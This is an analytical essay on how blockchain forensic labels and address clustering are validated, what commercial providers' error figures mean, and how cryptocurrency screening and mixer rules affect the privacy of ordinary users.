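The right label is sometimes unclear. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration*, studied schemes that recruit many people to pass along USDT, a dollar stablecoin, on the TRON blockchain. They collected cases from chats on the messaging app Telegram and checked the addresses against public tags. The recruits are usually ordinary people who have passed an exchange's identity checks. Some surely know what they are doing, and others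 may believe they have found easy part-time work, but their transactions have the same label in the dataset. An exchange might reasonably stop the payments in both cases, but it can't tell from the label what either person knew.

### Testing a provider's labels against themselves

Random labelling mistakes tend to lower a model's score, which gives researchers a chance to notice them, but systematic mistakes can raise it. If a provider's clustering wrongly merges a shop with a drug market, as nearly happened to the merchants who used BitPay, the shop's transactions carry the illicit label in both the training data and the test data. Flagging the shop then counts as a correct detection, and clearing it counts as an error.

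A test of this kind measures a model's agreement with the provider's labels. If a model reproduced 1,000 illicit labels exactly, its measured precision would be 100%, even if 100 of those labels belonged to innocent people and its true precision was 90%. Further testing on the same labels would not reveal the gap.

The circularity may be even greater in the 2019 dataset. According to Weber and colleagues, Elliptic's reasoning treated a large number of inputs and reused addresses as signs of a licit business, and fewer inputs as consistent with a criminal avoiding attention. The number of inputs is also one of the features given to the classifiers. To the extent that investigators used that rule, a model could do well by relearning it, and both the investigators and the model would flag a private person whose transactions happened to look cautious, for the same reason.

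Elliptic++ reuses the same labels, and the mixer study drew on Elliptic++ along with other public collections, so two models may agree only because their labels come from the same investigators. Federated learning, in which several companies train a model together without sharing their customer records, would not remove an error that all of them had bought from the same provider. Checking the labels independently requires evidence that the provider did not produce, such as the exchange's customer files in the Elliptic2 study or the records on a seized server.

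### A flag as the start of a review

Defenders of screening can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that 8% precision can be a great help if a flag only tells investigators where to look. In the example of a million wallets, an investigator who picks wallets at random finds one criminal in a thousand, while one who works through the flags finds about one in twelve.

The reply holds only if analysts properly review each flag. The example produces 10,890 flags, which would take about 5,400 hours to review at half an hour each, or a year's work for three analysts. If a company assigns only one analyst, that person will have ten minutes per case and will be tempted to accept the score without checking it.

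The reviewer also needs information that the model did not have. The exchange in the Elliptic2 study had identity documents and account histories, and it could have asked its customers for an explanation. An analyst who sees only the provider's score and a diagram of the same clusters can do little more than agree with the score, and the same is true of a language-model agent that drafts the case note from them. This is a particular problem for stablecoin issuers, which often have no file on the person holding their tokens.

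Even if reviewers confirmed 90% of the criminals in the flagged group and cleared 95% of the innocent people, they would confirm 810 criminals and about 500 innocent people, so nearly four in ten of the confirmed cases would still be wrong. If the company blocks the money before reviewing the cases, all 9,990 innocent holders lose access while they wait.

Finally, the company has to record the outcome of each review to measure the classifier's precision. Recall is harder to measure. The classifier in the example misses 100 criminals among some 989,000 unflagged wallets, so a random check of 1,000 of those wallets would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one criminal.

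## Commercial labels checked against known owners

To test labels independently, researchers need ground truth, meaning records from a source other than the provider that show who controlled an address. Such records are scarce. Police sometimes seize a service's server, with its list of addresses, and exchanges know which addresses are their own. Individuals also know their own addresses but rarely tell researchers.

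These tests are narrower than the classifier experiments. They check only whether an address belonged to the service named on its label, not whether the people who used it committed a crime.

### Early checks on the co-spend rule

Lightweight Bitcoin wallets don't store the whole ledger, so they request the transactions that concern them by sending out a compact filter meant to conceal exactly which addresses they hold. Harrigan and Fretter report that, in an early test, a researcher named Nick used a security flaw in these filters to learn which addresses belonged to the same wallet, then checked how many of them several clustering rules would have linked. According to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019), the co-spend heuristic alone could link 69.34% of the addresses on average.

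That is a striking result for privacy, but it measures only the links the rule got right. A rule that put every address on Bitcoin into one cluster would have scored 100%. To learn how often the co-spend rule groups addresses that belong to different people, researchers also need to know who owns the other addresses in a cluster.

In 2021, Möser and Narayanan still described clustering as "more intuitive than rigorous". They wanted to turn it into a science, but their test data came from the co-spend rule.

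### Three seized services

*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested a commercial product by comparing Chainalysis's attributions with records from three services that police had seized: BestMixer, a mixer, and Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, two online drug markets. Before designing the comparison, the researchers, from Delft University of Technology, interviewed front-line police about how they use such products and settled on three techniques.

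- Address overlap compares the list of addresses that Chainalysis attributes to a service with the list in the seized records.
- Money flows compares the payments into and out of the service as they appear in each source.
- Address roles takes account of what an address does for the service, such as receiving deposits or paying money out.

The techniques can produce very different results. Suppose a market has 1,000 addresses, of which 990 each receive one customer's deposit and 10 collect that money and pay the sellers. A provider that attributes only the 10 has an overlap of 1% but can see nearly all the money leaving the market. A provider that attributes only the 990 has an overlap of 99% but can't see where the money went. Police following the sellers' proceeds would prefer the labels on the 10, while an exchange checking whether its customers are buying drugs would prefer those on the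 990.

Lubbertsen and colleagues found that high coverage depends on attributing certain key addresses. This fits how clustering works, since an address that pays out alongside hundreds of others links them all, and a provider that misses it may find only fragments of the cluster.

The table combines the study's lowest and highest coverage with the breakdown by service from *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026), an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute.

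| Service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis attributed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 24.54% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | about 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 94.85% | 0.11% |

Lubbertsen and colleagues summarise the false positives as less than 0.5% and call the coverage a reliable lower bound. When Chainalysis attributed an address to one of these services, it was almost always right. This is strong evidence that labels of this kind are accurate, and it counts against the broad claim that commercial attribution is guesswork.

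The coverage figures support much less confidence. Chainalysis had no BestMixer label on three quarters of BestMixer's addresses, so an exchange that saw no such label on a deposit could infer little about whether the funds came from BestMixer. BestMixer was designed to hide the flow of funds, which may explain some of the gap.

Marrinan treats missed addresses as a consequence of strict standards, and mainly as a reason to think that crime is more common than providers report. But missed addresses can also hurt bystanders. Suppose a thief pays coins into an unlabelled BestMixer address, and the mixer uses them to pay Ana, who deposited clean money of her own. An analyst who recognises the mixer knows that the coins changed hands there, but one who doesn't may take the address for the thief's own wallet and conclude that the thief paid Ana. The study's false-positive figure would not count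 this false accusation, because nobody had labelled Ana's address as BestMixer's.

Coverage also changed over time, so a test run years after a seizure may evaluate better labels than those an exchange relied on when it stopped a particular payment.

### What the false positives are a percentage of

For a label such as "Hansa Market", the false-positive rate usually means the share of all addresses outside Hansa that Chainalysis placed inside it. The study's figure of 0.15% can't sensibly mean this, because it would put 336,000 outside addresses in one drug market's cluster, which nobody would describe as very few false positives. The largest cluster in Möser and Narayanan's work had 224 million addresses, so Bitcoin has at least that many, and 0.15% of them is 336,000.

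Marrinan reads the figure as the share of addresses in Chainalysis's tool that were wrong, which is far more plausible. On that reading, about 1 in 10,000 of the addresses labelled BestMixer was wrong, and about 15 in 10,000 of those labelled Hansa. The figure might instead be a share of each service's real addresses. Chainalysis found only a quarter of BestMixer's, so about 4 in 10,000 of its BestMixer labels would then be wrong. On either reading, very few of the labels were wrong.

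The distinction matters to anyone who uses the figure to predict how many customers a screen will wrongly stop. That prediction requires the share of innocent wallets that the screen flags, which the Delft study did not measure. With 95% recall, a false-positive rate of 0.01% and one criminal wallet in every thousand, the formula for precision gives about 90%, but this result is invalid because the 0.01% is not that share.

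### The advertised version

Chainalysis says on its product page that it has "a ~0.01% false positive rate and 95% illicit address coverage, independently validated". If Marrinan lists the figures in the right order, the page combines the study's best false positive rate with its best coverage, which came from different services. BestMixer had a false positive rate of 0.01% but coverage of about 25%, while Wall Street Market had 95% coverage and a false positive rate of 0.11%.

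*Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study* (Moen, 2025), a news summary of the company's statements, is more carefully worded in one respect, since it gives the true positive rate as "up to 94.85%". But it omits the lower end of the range. Giving the full range, between 25% and 95% depending on the service, would be equally true and much more useful to a compliance officer.

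According to Moen, the researchers had hoped to evaluate several providers, but only Chainalysis took part. The company deserves credit for that. Its rivals have no comparable result. Lubbertsen and colleagues still included a second provider in part of their analysis, and concluded from the comparison that results are difficult to generalise. A buyer therefore can't apply Chainalysis's scores to another company's labels, or assume that Chainalysis would do equally well on a fourth service.

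Chainalysis also claims on its product page that customers share thousands of addresses with it each day and that nobody has ever found a discrepancy between these and its data. A study of European companies suggests that such a test is rather easy to pass, although it sounds much larger than a test against three seized servers.

### Address lists from European companies

Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the co-spend rule without any provider's additions. Their ground truth was the lists of their own addresses that European crypto companies were legally required to report. Most of these companies are ordinary businesses that police approach for a customer's name, so the study complements the one on seized services.

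The results depended on which addresses Müller and colleagues counted. Among the addresses on the companies' lists, the rule never merged two companies. Its pairwise recall was 0.71, meaning that it put 71% of the pairs of listed addresses belonging to the same company in the same cluster. When they counted every address in the clusters, including unlisted ones, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44.

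An invented example shows how both can be true. An exchange called North lists 10 addresses, and a smaller one called South lists 4. The co-spend rule groups 9 of North's addresses with 11 unlisted ones in a single cluster and leaves the tenth on its own. It puts each of South's 4 addresses in a separate cluster with 3 unlisted ones.

North's ten addresses make 45 pairs and South's four make 6, for a total of 51. The rule finds the 36 pairs among the nine North addresses it clustered and none of South's, so its pairwise recall is 36/51, or 0.71. It does not merge North with South. The results look much worse when judged by whole clusters. For each exchange, the table uses the cluster that holds the most of its addresses, or any one of the tied clusters if there is a tie.

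| Measure | North | South | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found, listed addresses only | 36 of 45 | 0 of 6 | 0.71 |
| Precision: share of the cluster that is on the exchange's list | 9 of 20 | 1 of 4 | 0.35 (average) |
| Recall: share of the exchange's list that is in the cluster | 9 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 0.58 (average) |

The rule failed completely to reassemble South, but this hardly affects the pairwise score because South supplies only 6 of the 51 pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of addresses, so one big company can determine the result. Müller and colleagues found the same pattern using nine established metrics, which are more elaborate than these averages. The 0.71 came mainly from one large service, and the rule failed almost completely on some of the others.

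An unlisted address in a cluster is not necessarily a mistake, so the low precision needs careful interpretation. North may have forgotten 11 old addresses, or the law may not have required it to report them. In that case, all 20 addresses are North's and the cluster's true precision is 100%. If the 11 belong to strangers, it is 45%. The list doesn't show who owns the 11. The study's 0.36 is therefore best read as a pessimistic estimate of precision, and the absence of mergers among listed addresses as an optimistic result.

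Incomplete lists don't explain the missed links in the same way. If a company says that two addresses are its own and the rule doesn't group them, the rule has missed a link. That miss may have been unavoidable, though, because the co-spend rule relies on transaction inputs, and an address that has received money but never spent it has never supplied one.

This also helps reconcile the study with *Ghost Clusters*, where nearly every label was right. A seized database is probably closer to a complete list of a service's addresses, so an extra address in the cluster is more likely to be a real error, and there were hardly any. Chainalysis also uses more than the co-spend rule. It mentions hundreds of service-specific rules on its product page, and may have removed bad merges that the co-spend rule alone would have left in.

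However, the study weakens the claim about customers' addresses. Among listed addresses, even the bare co-spend rule never confused one company with another. Daily comparisons with customers' own lists could find no contradiction for years even if the clusters also contained many addresses belonging to people who send no lists.

The harm from such a mistake depends on the label. A stranger whose address is wrongly placed in an exchange's cluster gets a harmless label, whereas one placed in a drug market's cluster gets an illicit label. In the exchange's case, police who ask it about the stranger waste an inquiry. Müller and colleagues warn prosecutors and judges that the rule's reliability varies with the metric and the service.

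### A mixer rewritten as Bitcoin transactions

The worst error rates so far come from a test that its own designers call brutal. The source is *Hazy Transparency* (2026), the exchange MEXC's repost of a February column from the news site Blockhead. The column doesn't name its writers, who say that they contributed to a court brief disputing the reliability of Chainalysis's tools and that they had already released their preliminary results. Without their names, a reader can't tell whether they work for a Chainalysis competitor.

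The researchers started with Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. Its users pay into a common pool and later withdraw to another address, using a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit without revealing which one. Since the co-spend rule doesn't work on Ethereum payments, the researchers rewrote the activity in Bitcoin's format. They treated each unbroken run of deposits as the inputs of one transaction and the following run of withdrawals as its outputs, so 10 deposits and then 10 withdrawals became one transaction with 10 inputs and 10 outputs. Further code dealt with money left in the pool. The result resembles a CoinJoin, in which several people deliberately pay together.

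The researchers then ran the co-spend rule on the rewritten transactions for ten Tornado Cash pools. Their own code had produced the data, so they knew which addresses represented the mixer and which represented its users.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| False positives (users' addresses assigned to the mixer) | at least 7% in every pool |
| False negatives (the mixer's addresses left out) | at least 18% in every pool |
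| The two rates added together | at least 46% in every pool |
| Pools in which both rates exceeded 50% | 4 of 10 |

If someone assigns addresses to the mixer at random with probability q, the false-positive rate is q and the false-negative rate is 1 − q, so the two always add up to 100%. The co-spend rule's two rates added up to more than 100% in four pools, so it did worse there than random guessing.

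This is unsurprising, because the conversion produces transactions whose inputs come from many people. The paper acknowledges that the rule's assumptions "do not hold at all for Tornado Cash". It defends the exercise by arguing that an investigator examining an unfamiliar service may not know whether the assumptions hold there.

That defence has some force, but the test skips a step that a competent analyst would take. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) states that nobody should apply the co-spend rule to CoinJoins. In LexHost's *The New Phrenology*, Patrick Tan of ChainArgos, a rival of Chainalysis, quotes a Chainalysis founder making the same point. Commercial tools may therefore remove CoinJoins before clustering, but the column's test did not use a commercial tool. Its figures show what happens when nothing is filtered out, and they give no error rate for Chainalysis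 or any other provider.

None of these studies measured how often commercial filters miss joint transactions or discard genuine links, which would be more useful to know. If a filter misses one joint transaction, the rule merges all the participants' clusters, not just the addresses they used in that transaction. Three people with 50, 200 and 3 addresses would be treated as one owner with 253. If a filter is too cautious, it discards genuine links and splits real wallets into pieces.

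How much this matters depends partly on how common joint transactions are, which is disputed. Tan writes that about one in three Bitcoin transactions was a CoinJoin in the period relevant to one American prosecution. But Tan's chapter describes CoinJoins as transactions with multiple inputs and outputs, and many ordinary payments fit that description, as they did in Smolenkova and colleagues' mixer study. If the count used such a broad definition, it is weak evidence of how often strangers paid together.

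*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to find clusters that wrongly combine different owners' addresses. A neural network assigns each address a position based on its place in the whole pattern of transactions, and a second procedure joins nearby addresses step by step into a tree. If a cluster from the co-spend rule consists of two branches that meet only near the top of the tree, it may contain two owners. But the network is also trained to stay consistent with the existing clusters, so it could reproduce their mistakes. It would need testing against known owners as much as the co-spend rule does.

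The column makes a better argument when it calls the *Ghost Clusters* study "in-sample", meaning that the people who built the tool could already have seen the answers. Police had seized the three services long before the test, and Chainalysis works closely with police. The strongest version of this objection is that Chainalysis simply loaded the seized address lists. The BestMixer result doesn't fit that, because Chainalysis would then have attributed nearly all of the addresses, not a quarter of them. For Wall Street Market, the coverage of 94.85% can't rule it out. A milder version is that the company developed its rules on services like these and might do worse on others, which three servers aren't enough to test.

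### When providers disagree

Where no seized server exists, one can at least compare two providers' labels. When Roman Sterlingov was prosecuted for running the mixer Bitcoin Fog, the defence relied on an analyst named Still at CipherTrace, a provider that Mastercard had bought. According to Bitcoin Magazine, which is openly hostile to Chainalysis, CipherTrace calculated a discrepancy of about 64% for Chainalysis's "behavioural" clustering of Bitcoin Fog. This method assigns addresses to a service because their transactions share a pattern, and the analyst considered it overly inclusive.

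The 64% disagreement is alarming, but it is weak evidence about Bitcoin Fog, because it shows that at least one company's labels are wrong without showing which. Mastercard later withdrew the testimony and called the CipherTrace data behind it unverifiable and unauditable, as Fortune (2024) reported. Tan reports that the prosecution's own expert conceded that no academic study or independent assessment had examined the behavioural method behind the other company's labels.

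A single label can rest on methods of very different quality. The same article reports false discovery rates of 0.62% and 0.02% for two other rules, FindNext and FindNext2, meaning that fewer than one in a hundred of their links are wrong. An exchange employee who sees only "Bitcoin Fog" beside an address can't tell whether the label came from a well-tested rule.

Tan also writes that Chainalysis's software missed 20% of the Bitcoin Fog addresses the government had identified. That would put its coverage at 80%, within the range the Delft researchers found, although a list compiled by investigators is weaker ground truth than a service's own database.

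Published crime totals can make providers look more consistent than their labels are. Marrinan reports that the FBI's figure for cryptocurrency scam losses in 2024, $16.6 billion, was 67% above Chainalysis's estimate and 55% above that of TRM Labs. These percentages imply estimates of about $9.9 billion and $10.7 billion, which differ by only 8%. But two companies could arrive at similar totals from largely different lists of addresses. If a person's address were on only one of the lists, an exchange relying on that list could refuse a deposit that an exchange relying on the other would accept.

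### Scores, private people and services still running

All of these tests check attributions, but an exchange usually acts on a risk score. A seized database can show that an address belonged to BestMixer, but not how risky a customer is who received money two steps away from that address, because the risk depends on the taint rule, the weight the provider gives to mixers and what the customer was doing. Chainalysis could have every BestMixer address right and still give Ana an unreasonable score. Testing scores requires later findings about the people scored, such as the exchange's review of 52 accounts for the Elliptic2 study. It also requires a similar review of people with low scores.

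The tests also concern services, which can have many thousands of addresses, so a few of other people's addresses in the cluster barely change the percentages. For a private person with five addresses, one false merge can link all five to a criminal's whole history. Nick's experiment came closest to testing individuals, but it measured how many of a wallet's addresses the rule found, not whether anyone had attached the right name to them.

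Labels are hardest to check for services that police have not yet seized, because the seized ones are not a random sample. Police are more likely to find a service whose addresses cluster well, so tests on seized services probably overstate the accuracy of the methods that helped to find them. Providers also have time after a seizure to correct their labels. Comparing the seized server with a copy of the labels made before the raid would keep those corrections out of the test. The test would still omit every service that police never found, and any honest business wrongly labelled illicit that has no server for police to seize.

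## What screening reveals about users

Screening can harm people even when every label is right. An exchange or a provider has to look through a person's payments before it can clear that person, and most of the people it screens have done nothing wrong.

### Naming businesses by paying them

Re-identification means attaching real identities to records that don't contain names. In 2013, Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the term to the test payments they used to tag Bitcoin services.

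The method worked on almost every kind of business. The team collected payouts from 11 mining pools and could tag 10 of them. The other, Eligius, paid its miners directly out of newly created coins, so none of its own addresses appeared as the payer. The team also kept money with 10 wallet services and 18 exchanges that stored customers' funds, and used 8 exchanges that only converted currency. Three of the wallet services kept each customer's money separate, and the team could link few of their addresses. After clustering, the tags covered about 15% of Bitcoin's addresses.

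The researchers named businesses but did not try to name private people. They pointed out, however, that a few exchanges handled a growing share of the traffic, and that an agency with the power to subpoena company records would be well placed to identify who was paying whom. Such an agency can follow a payment on the public ledger to an exchange, then ask it for the customer's name.

### What one identity check opens up

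Suppose Ana has used Bitcoin since 2021 without showing anyone identification. In March 2026 she opens an exchange account, submits a copy of her passport, buys 0.5 bitcoin and withdraws it to a new address, C, in her wallet. The wallet already holds 0.2 bitcoin at an older address, A. In April she buys a car for 0.6 bitcoin, and the wallet must draw on both addresses to pay for it.

| Date | Entry on the ledger | What it tells someone who knows that C is Ana's |
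|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | An employer pays 0.3 to A | Where she worked and what she was paid |
| June 2023 | A pays 0.1 to a clinic and keeps 0.2 | That she may have been a patient |
| March 2026 | The exchange pays 0.5 to C | Nothing new to the exchange |
| April 2026 | A and C together pay 0.6 to a car dealer, and 0.1 goes to a new address, D | That A is hers, and probably D |
| January 2028 | D pays 0.1 to a political campaign | Whom she supports |

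The exchange checked Ana's passport once, and that check exposes payments from five years before it and two years after. Until April, the exchange knew only about address C. The car purchase then linked C to address A through the co-spend heuristic, and the change from the purchase led to address D.

Someone reading the table this way also needs labels for the employer, the clinic and the campaign. Organisations sometimes publish their own addresses, and providers sell labels for many more. If a clustering rule wrongly merges Ana's wallet with a stranger's, the exchange may attach the stranger's clinic visit to her name.

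On Ethereum, an exchange may not need clustering because many people use a single address for everything. An exchange that sends money to such an address can immediately see all of that address's past transactions.

The employer that paid A in 2021 can follow the same trail without seeing a passport. A thief who steals the exchange's customer files can follow it too. *Mixed Signals* (Miedema, Lubbertsen et al., 2023) lists two ways in which criminals exploit this openness. In "dusting", an attacker sends tiny amounts to many addresses and watches how the owners spend them, trying to work out who they are. In "address poisoning", an attacker puts a lookalike address into a victim's payment history, hoping the victim will copy it by mistake.

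### How a public ledger differs from a bank's records

Bank records contain more information about customers in some ways than any blockchain does, including their names and often the names of the people they pay. But outsiders generally need the customer's consent, a legal power or a security breach to see those records, and a breach exposes only what the thief copies.

Anyone can read the full transaction history on a public ledger, but it doesn't include names. Someone who learns who owns an address can link that person to the address's entire history. Data-protection law may give Ana rights over the exchange's file on her, but no company can delete her entries from the ledger.

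Old payments also become easier to trace as methods improve. Anyone can run a newer model on transactions from years earlier. One example is Möser and Narayanan's random forest, which identifies the output that returns change to the sender. Someone who paid carefully by the standards of 2013 had no way to prepare for such later methods.

FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) argues for more reporting, but it also says that most public ledgers make it "possible to know someone's entire financial history on the blockchain" and that people use mixers to avoid this.

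### Habits that identify people

Ana could try to keep her affairs separate by using several Ethereum addresses and never sending money between them. In *Blockchain is Watching You*, Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020) tried to link such addresses through their owners' habits. They looked for quasi-identifiers, which are facts that seem harmless alone but together fit only a few people, such as a postcode and a date of birth.

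The researchers used three quasi-identifiers to try to link addresses. The first was the time of day at which an address is active, which can suggest a time zone and a daily routine. The second was the fees the owner chooses to pay. The third came from graph representation learning, which places addresses close together if they have similar surroundings in the network of payments. For ground truth, the researchers used the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people register a readable name for an address. They report that the quasi-identifiers succeeded in linking addresses.

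An invented example shows how weak clues can narrow a search when combined. Suppose that, of a million active addresses, one in six is used at the same hours as Ana's known address, one in ten pays similar fees, and one in fifty has a similar position in the network. If these traits are independent, about 330 addresses share all three, too many to identify one as Ana's. An investigator who also knows roughly when Ana moved her money, and how much, may be left with only a handful. The investigator may also pick the closest match and be wrong about who owns it.

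People who register a public name have chosen to be findable, and they may be less careful in other ways. So tests on them could overstate how well these methods work on someone who is trying to stay private.

Béres and colleagues also describe an attack on systems that hide the amounts of payments. The attacker sends the victim a distinctive sum and looks for it when money leaves the system. They call this a variant of the "Danaan gift", after the Trojan horse. The victim doesn't have to do anything wrong or even agree to the payment.

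### Who used BestMixer

Mixers are designed to break these trails. Dutch police gathered unusually direct evidence about the customers of one mixer, BestMixer, by tapping its servers before shutting it down in May 2019. They gave Miedema and colleagues 739 files of captured network traffic. The taps ran on and off from July 2018, with ordinary web traffic available for 151 days. They recorded the addresses customers paid into, the addresses where they wanted their money sent, the amounts, and the IP addresses they connected from.

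| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Users | 8,838 |
| Mixing transactions | 15,574 |
| Total value | about $45 million |
| Average transaction | $2,887.60 |
| Users who came back | 23% |
| Transactions from a disguised internet address | 61% |
| Average number of addresses receiving the mixed money | 1.34 |

Most BestMixer customers took few precautions. In about four in ten transactions, they connected without disguising their internet address, which police can often trace to a household. The site encouraged people to spread their money over several addresses by displaying a "mixing strength meter", like the one on a password form, but most seem to have used only one. Customers who connected through Tor, which hides where a connection comes from, used 1.66 addresses on average and sent $12,455 per transaction, more than four times the overall average.

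These habits don't reveal motives, because a careless launderer and an ordinary person with little technical knowledge would leave much the same records. Miedema and colleagues suggest that customers could not judge how well BestMixer protected them, and that people who needed to cash out criminal proceeds may have had to accept the risk. They also give lawful reasons to use a mixer, such as hiding purchases from a web shop or avoiding targeted theft. The taps don't show how many customers had each reason.

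BestMixer's users are also unrepresentative of mixer users in general. The service advertised in the underground economy and paid for referrals through DeepDotWeb, a site about dark markets. This advertising was one of the reasons for the police operation. It probably attracted more criminals than a privacy tool built into an ordinary wallet would.

Customers with lawful reasons had wanted to stop strangers from connecting their payments, but in doing so they gave one company a list of the connections. The police then obtained the list, and researchers obtained it after them.

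### When a risk score counts mixing against someone

Miedema and colleagues warn that because a mixer doesn't check identities, all its users' funds could be classified as "from an illicit source". Screening providers can apply a milder version of this by adding points to a risk score for any contact with a mixer.

Mixer use can be evidence of crime even when most mixer users are innocent. If 1,000 of a million wallets belong to criminals, and 20% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else use a mixer, there are 200 criminal mixer users and 9,990 innocent ones. A mixer user is then about 20 times as likely as the average wallet owner to be a criminal, but the chance is still only about 2%.

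These numbers are invented, and the true share could be far higher for a mixer that mainly serves thieves. FinCEN stated in 2023 that a growing percentage of the transactions mixers handled came from likely illicit sources. That growth doesn't show how high the percentage is, and the percentage of users involved could be quite different because one gang can make thousands of transactions.

A provider that raises a user's risk score for mixing penalizes a choice that may be lawful. Whether mixing is legal depends on the country and the service (US sanctions put Tornado Cash off limits for a time), but wanting to hide one's salary from a shopkeeper is not an offence. The penalty can also change who uses mixers. If it drives away people with lawful reasons while launderers stay, launderers make up a larger share of users, and the penalty looks more justified than it did at first.

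A more defensible score would treat mixing as one clue among several and show which clues contributed. An exchange could then distinguish a customer with a recent link to a known theft from one flagged only for mixing, which it can't do from a single number.

### The case for watching

People who support tracing argue that it helps victims of theft. Bitcoin payments are irreversible, so victims can't have them cancelled the way they might with a card payment. Often their best hope is that someone traces the coins to an exchange and has them frozen before the thief cashes out. A mixer can prevent this by hiding where the coins went.

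FinCEN's case is largely about national security. It argues that North Korea steals cryptocurrency to pay for weapons of mass destruction. In March 2022, hackers under North Korean control took almost $620 million from the Ronin Bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity, and laundered some of the proceeds through two mixers, Blender.io and Tornado Cash. Sellers on dark markets also use mixers, as do ransomware gangs, which lock victims' computers and demand payment. Mixers rarely if ever give their records to the authorities, so an exchange can take in stolen money with no way of knowing.

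Another argument for tracing is that it can intrude less on privacy than bank reporting does. Governments can't see inside banks, so they require banks to collect and report a great deal about everybody in advance. On a public ledger, investigators can wait for a crime, follow the money, and ask one exchange for one name. The subpoena argument from 2013 and the BestMixer operation, in which police gathered evidence from a single suspect service, both support this.

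Screening the public ledger would be worth accepting if governments gave up blanket collection of customer data in return. So far, exchanges collect and report customer data as banks do, and screen the ledger as well. The BestMixer taps also captured every customer whose traffic passed through the tapped connection, whether or not the police suspected them.

### The mixer rule that FinCEN withdrew

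In October 2023, FinCEN proposed extra record-keeping and reporting requirements for cryptocurrency mixing with a foreign connection. It relied on Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury impose special measures on a class of transactions it finds to be "of primary money laundering concern", and found that such mixing was one. The requirements would have applied whenever an American financial firm knew, suspected or had reason to suspect that a transaction involved this kind of mixing.

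FinCEN expected the proposed reports to help police identify criminals and the added transparency to make mixing less useful to them. The proposal would not have banned mixers or frozen anyone's money. FinCEN acknowledged that cryptocurrency has legitimate uses, and the law required it to consider how much people used mixing for legitimate business.

The definition of mixing caused difficulty because FinCEN listed six methods of obscuring transactions, most of which resemble things people do for innocent reasons.

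| Method on FinCEN's list | An ordinary activity that can look the same |
|---|---|
| Pooling several people's funds | A company holding its customers' money together |
| Splitting one payment into smaller ones | Paying in instalments |
| Using software to coordinate several people's transactions | Friends making a joint payment |
| Passing money through single-use addresses | A Bitcoin wallet sending change to new addresses |
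| Exchanging one cryptocurrency for another | Trading |
| Delaying a payment | Scheduling a payment |

FinCEN described these as ways to obscure a transaction, so it was not targeting instalment plans. But an exchange sees a pattern on the ledger and has to guess its purpose. For single-use addresses, the proposal covered a series of "unnatural" transactions with the "purpose or effect" of hiding where funds came from or went, so it could include customers who didn't intend to hide anything. A cautious compliance officer would have had good reason to report doubtful cases, since the customer would bear most of the harm from an unnecessary report. The officer would also have had to guess whether a transaction had a foreign connection, because the ledger doesn't record where anyone is.

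On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. At the same time, it withdrew another that would have required firms to keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions with "unhosted" wallets, which people run themselves. FinCEN explained in one sentence that it had considered the public comments and was acting as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and of efforts to make digital-asset rules "fit-for-purpose".

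In that announcement, FinCEN does not retract its findings about North Korea and ransomware or accept the privacy objection. The government will not require a special report on every suspected mixer transaction, but an exchange may still buy a score that penalises customers for mixing, set its own threshold, and file an ordinary suspicious activity report.

### Federated screening: sharing a model without sharing labels

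Some researchers have looked for ways to screen while revealing less. Exchanges could train a better classifier together, because each knows things about its customers that its rivals don't, but pooling their files would create one enormous record of people's finances. In *Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose AEGIS, a five-step federated system in which each exchange trains without sharing its labels.

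1. The system describes each address by 15 numbers from the public ledger, such as how many parties it deals with, and 7 scores for patterns associated with laundering, including peeling chains and a star shape typical of mixers.
2. The exchanges train a shared graph network. Each one improves a copy using its own labels and passes on the resulting model weights, which a coordinator averages.
3. Each exchange adds an "expert", a small model that corrects the shared score using what that exchange's labels have taught it.
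4. For each new address, a further component called a router picks the two most relevant experts and decides how much weight each gets.
5. Before using the system, the designers test several blends of it with two simpler models on data set aside for the purpose. They fix the best blend and the threshold, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit a result.

The score from steps 2 to 4 is

score(x) = base(x) + w₁(x)Δ₁(x) + w₂(x)Δ₂(x),

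where base(x) is the shared model's score for address x, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two experts' corrections, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the shared score is 0.4, and the experts propose +1.0 with weight 0.7 and −0.5 with weight 0.3, the result is 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.95.

The team compared AEGIS with eight other federated methods on seven networks built around sanctioned or seized addresses and one network of Ethereum phishing. The table gives averages for AEGIS, its closest rival and a simple baseline that ignores links between addresses.

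| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.839 |
| FedGraph-VASP | 0.763 | 0.797 | 0.751 |
| FedAvg | 0.844 | 0.643 | 0.716 |

Nearly all of AEGIS's gain over FedGraph-VASP is in precision, which is the gain customers would want. Judged by the labels, about 11% of AEGIS's flags were wrong, compared with 24% of FedGraph-VASP's. AEGIS had the best F1 on seven of the eight networks. On the eighth, which had only 89 positive examples, it fell back on its simplest component and scored 0.604, behind FedAux at 0.641.

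The labels are a serious weakness. In the seven sanctions networks, Mao and colleagues counted listed addresses as illicit and generally treated every unlabelled address that had dealt directly with one as a "laundering intermediary". They started from 592 listed addresses across the seven networks, and the largest network has 24,769 positive examples, so at least 97% of its positives were included because of whom they dealt with. These could include a shopkeeper who once sold something to a listed person, and flagging that shopkeeper would raise the model's score.

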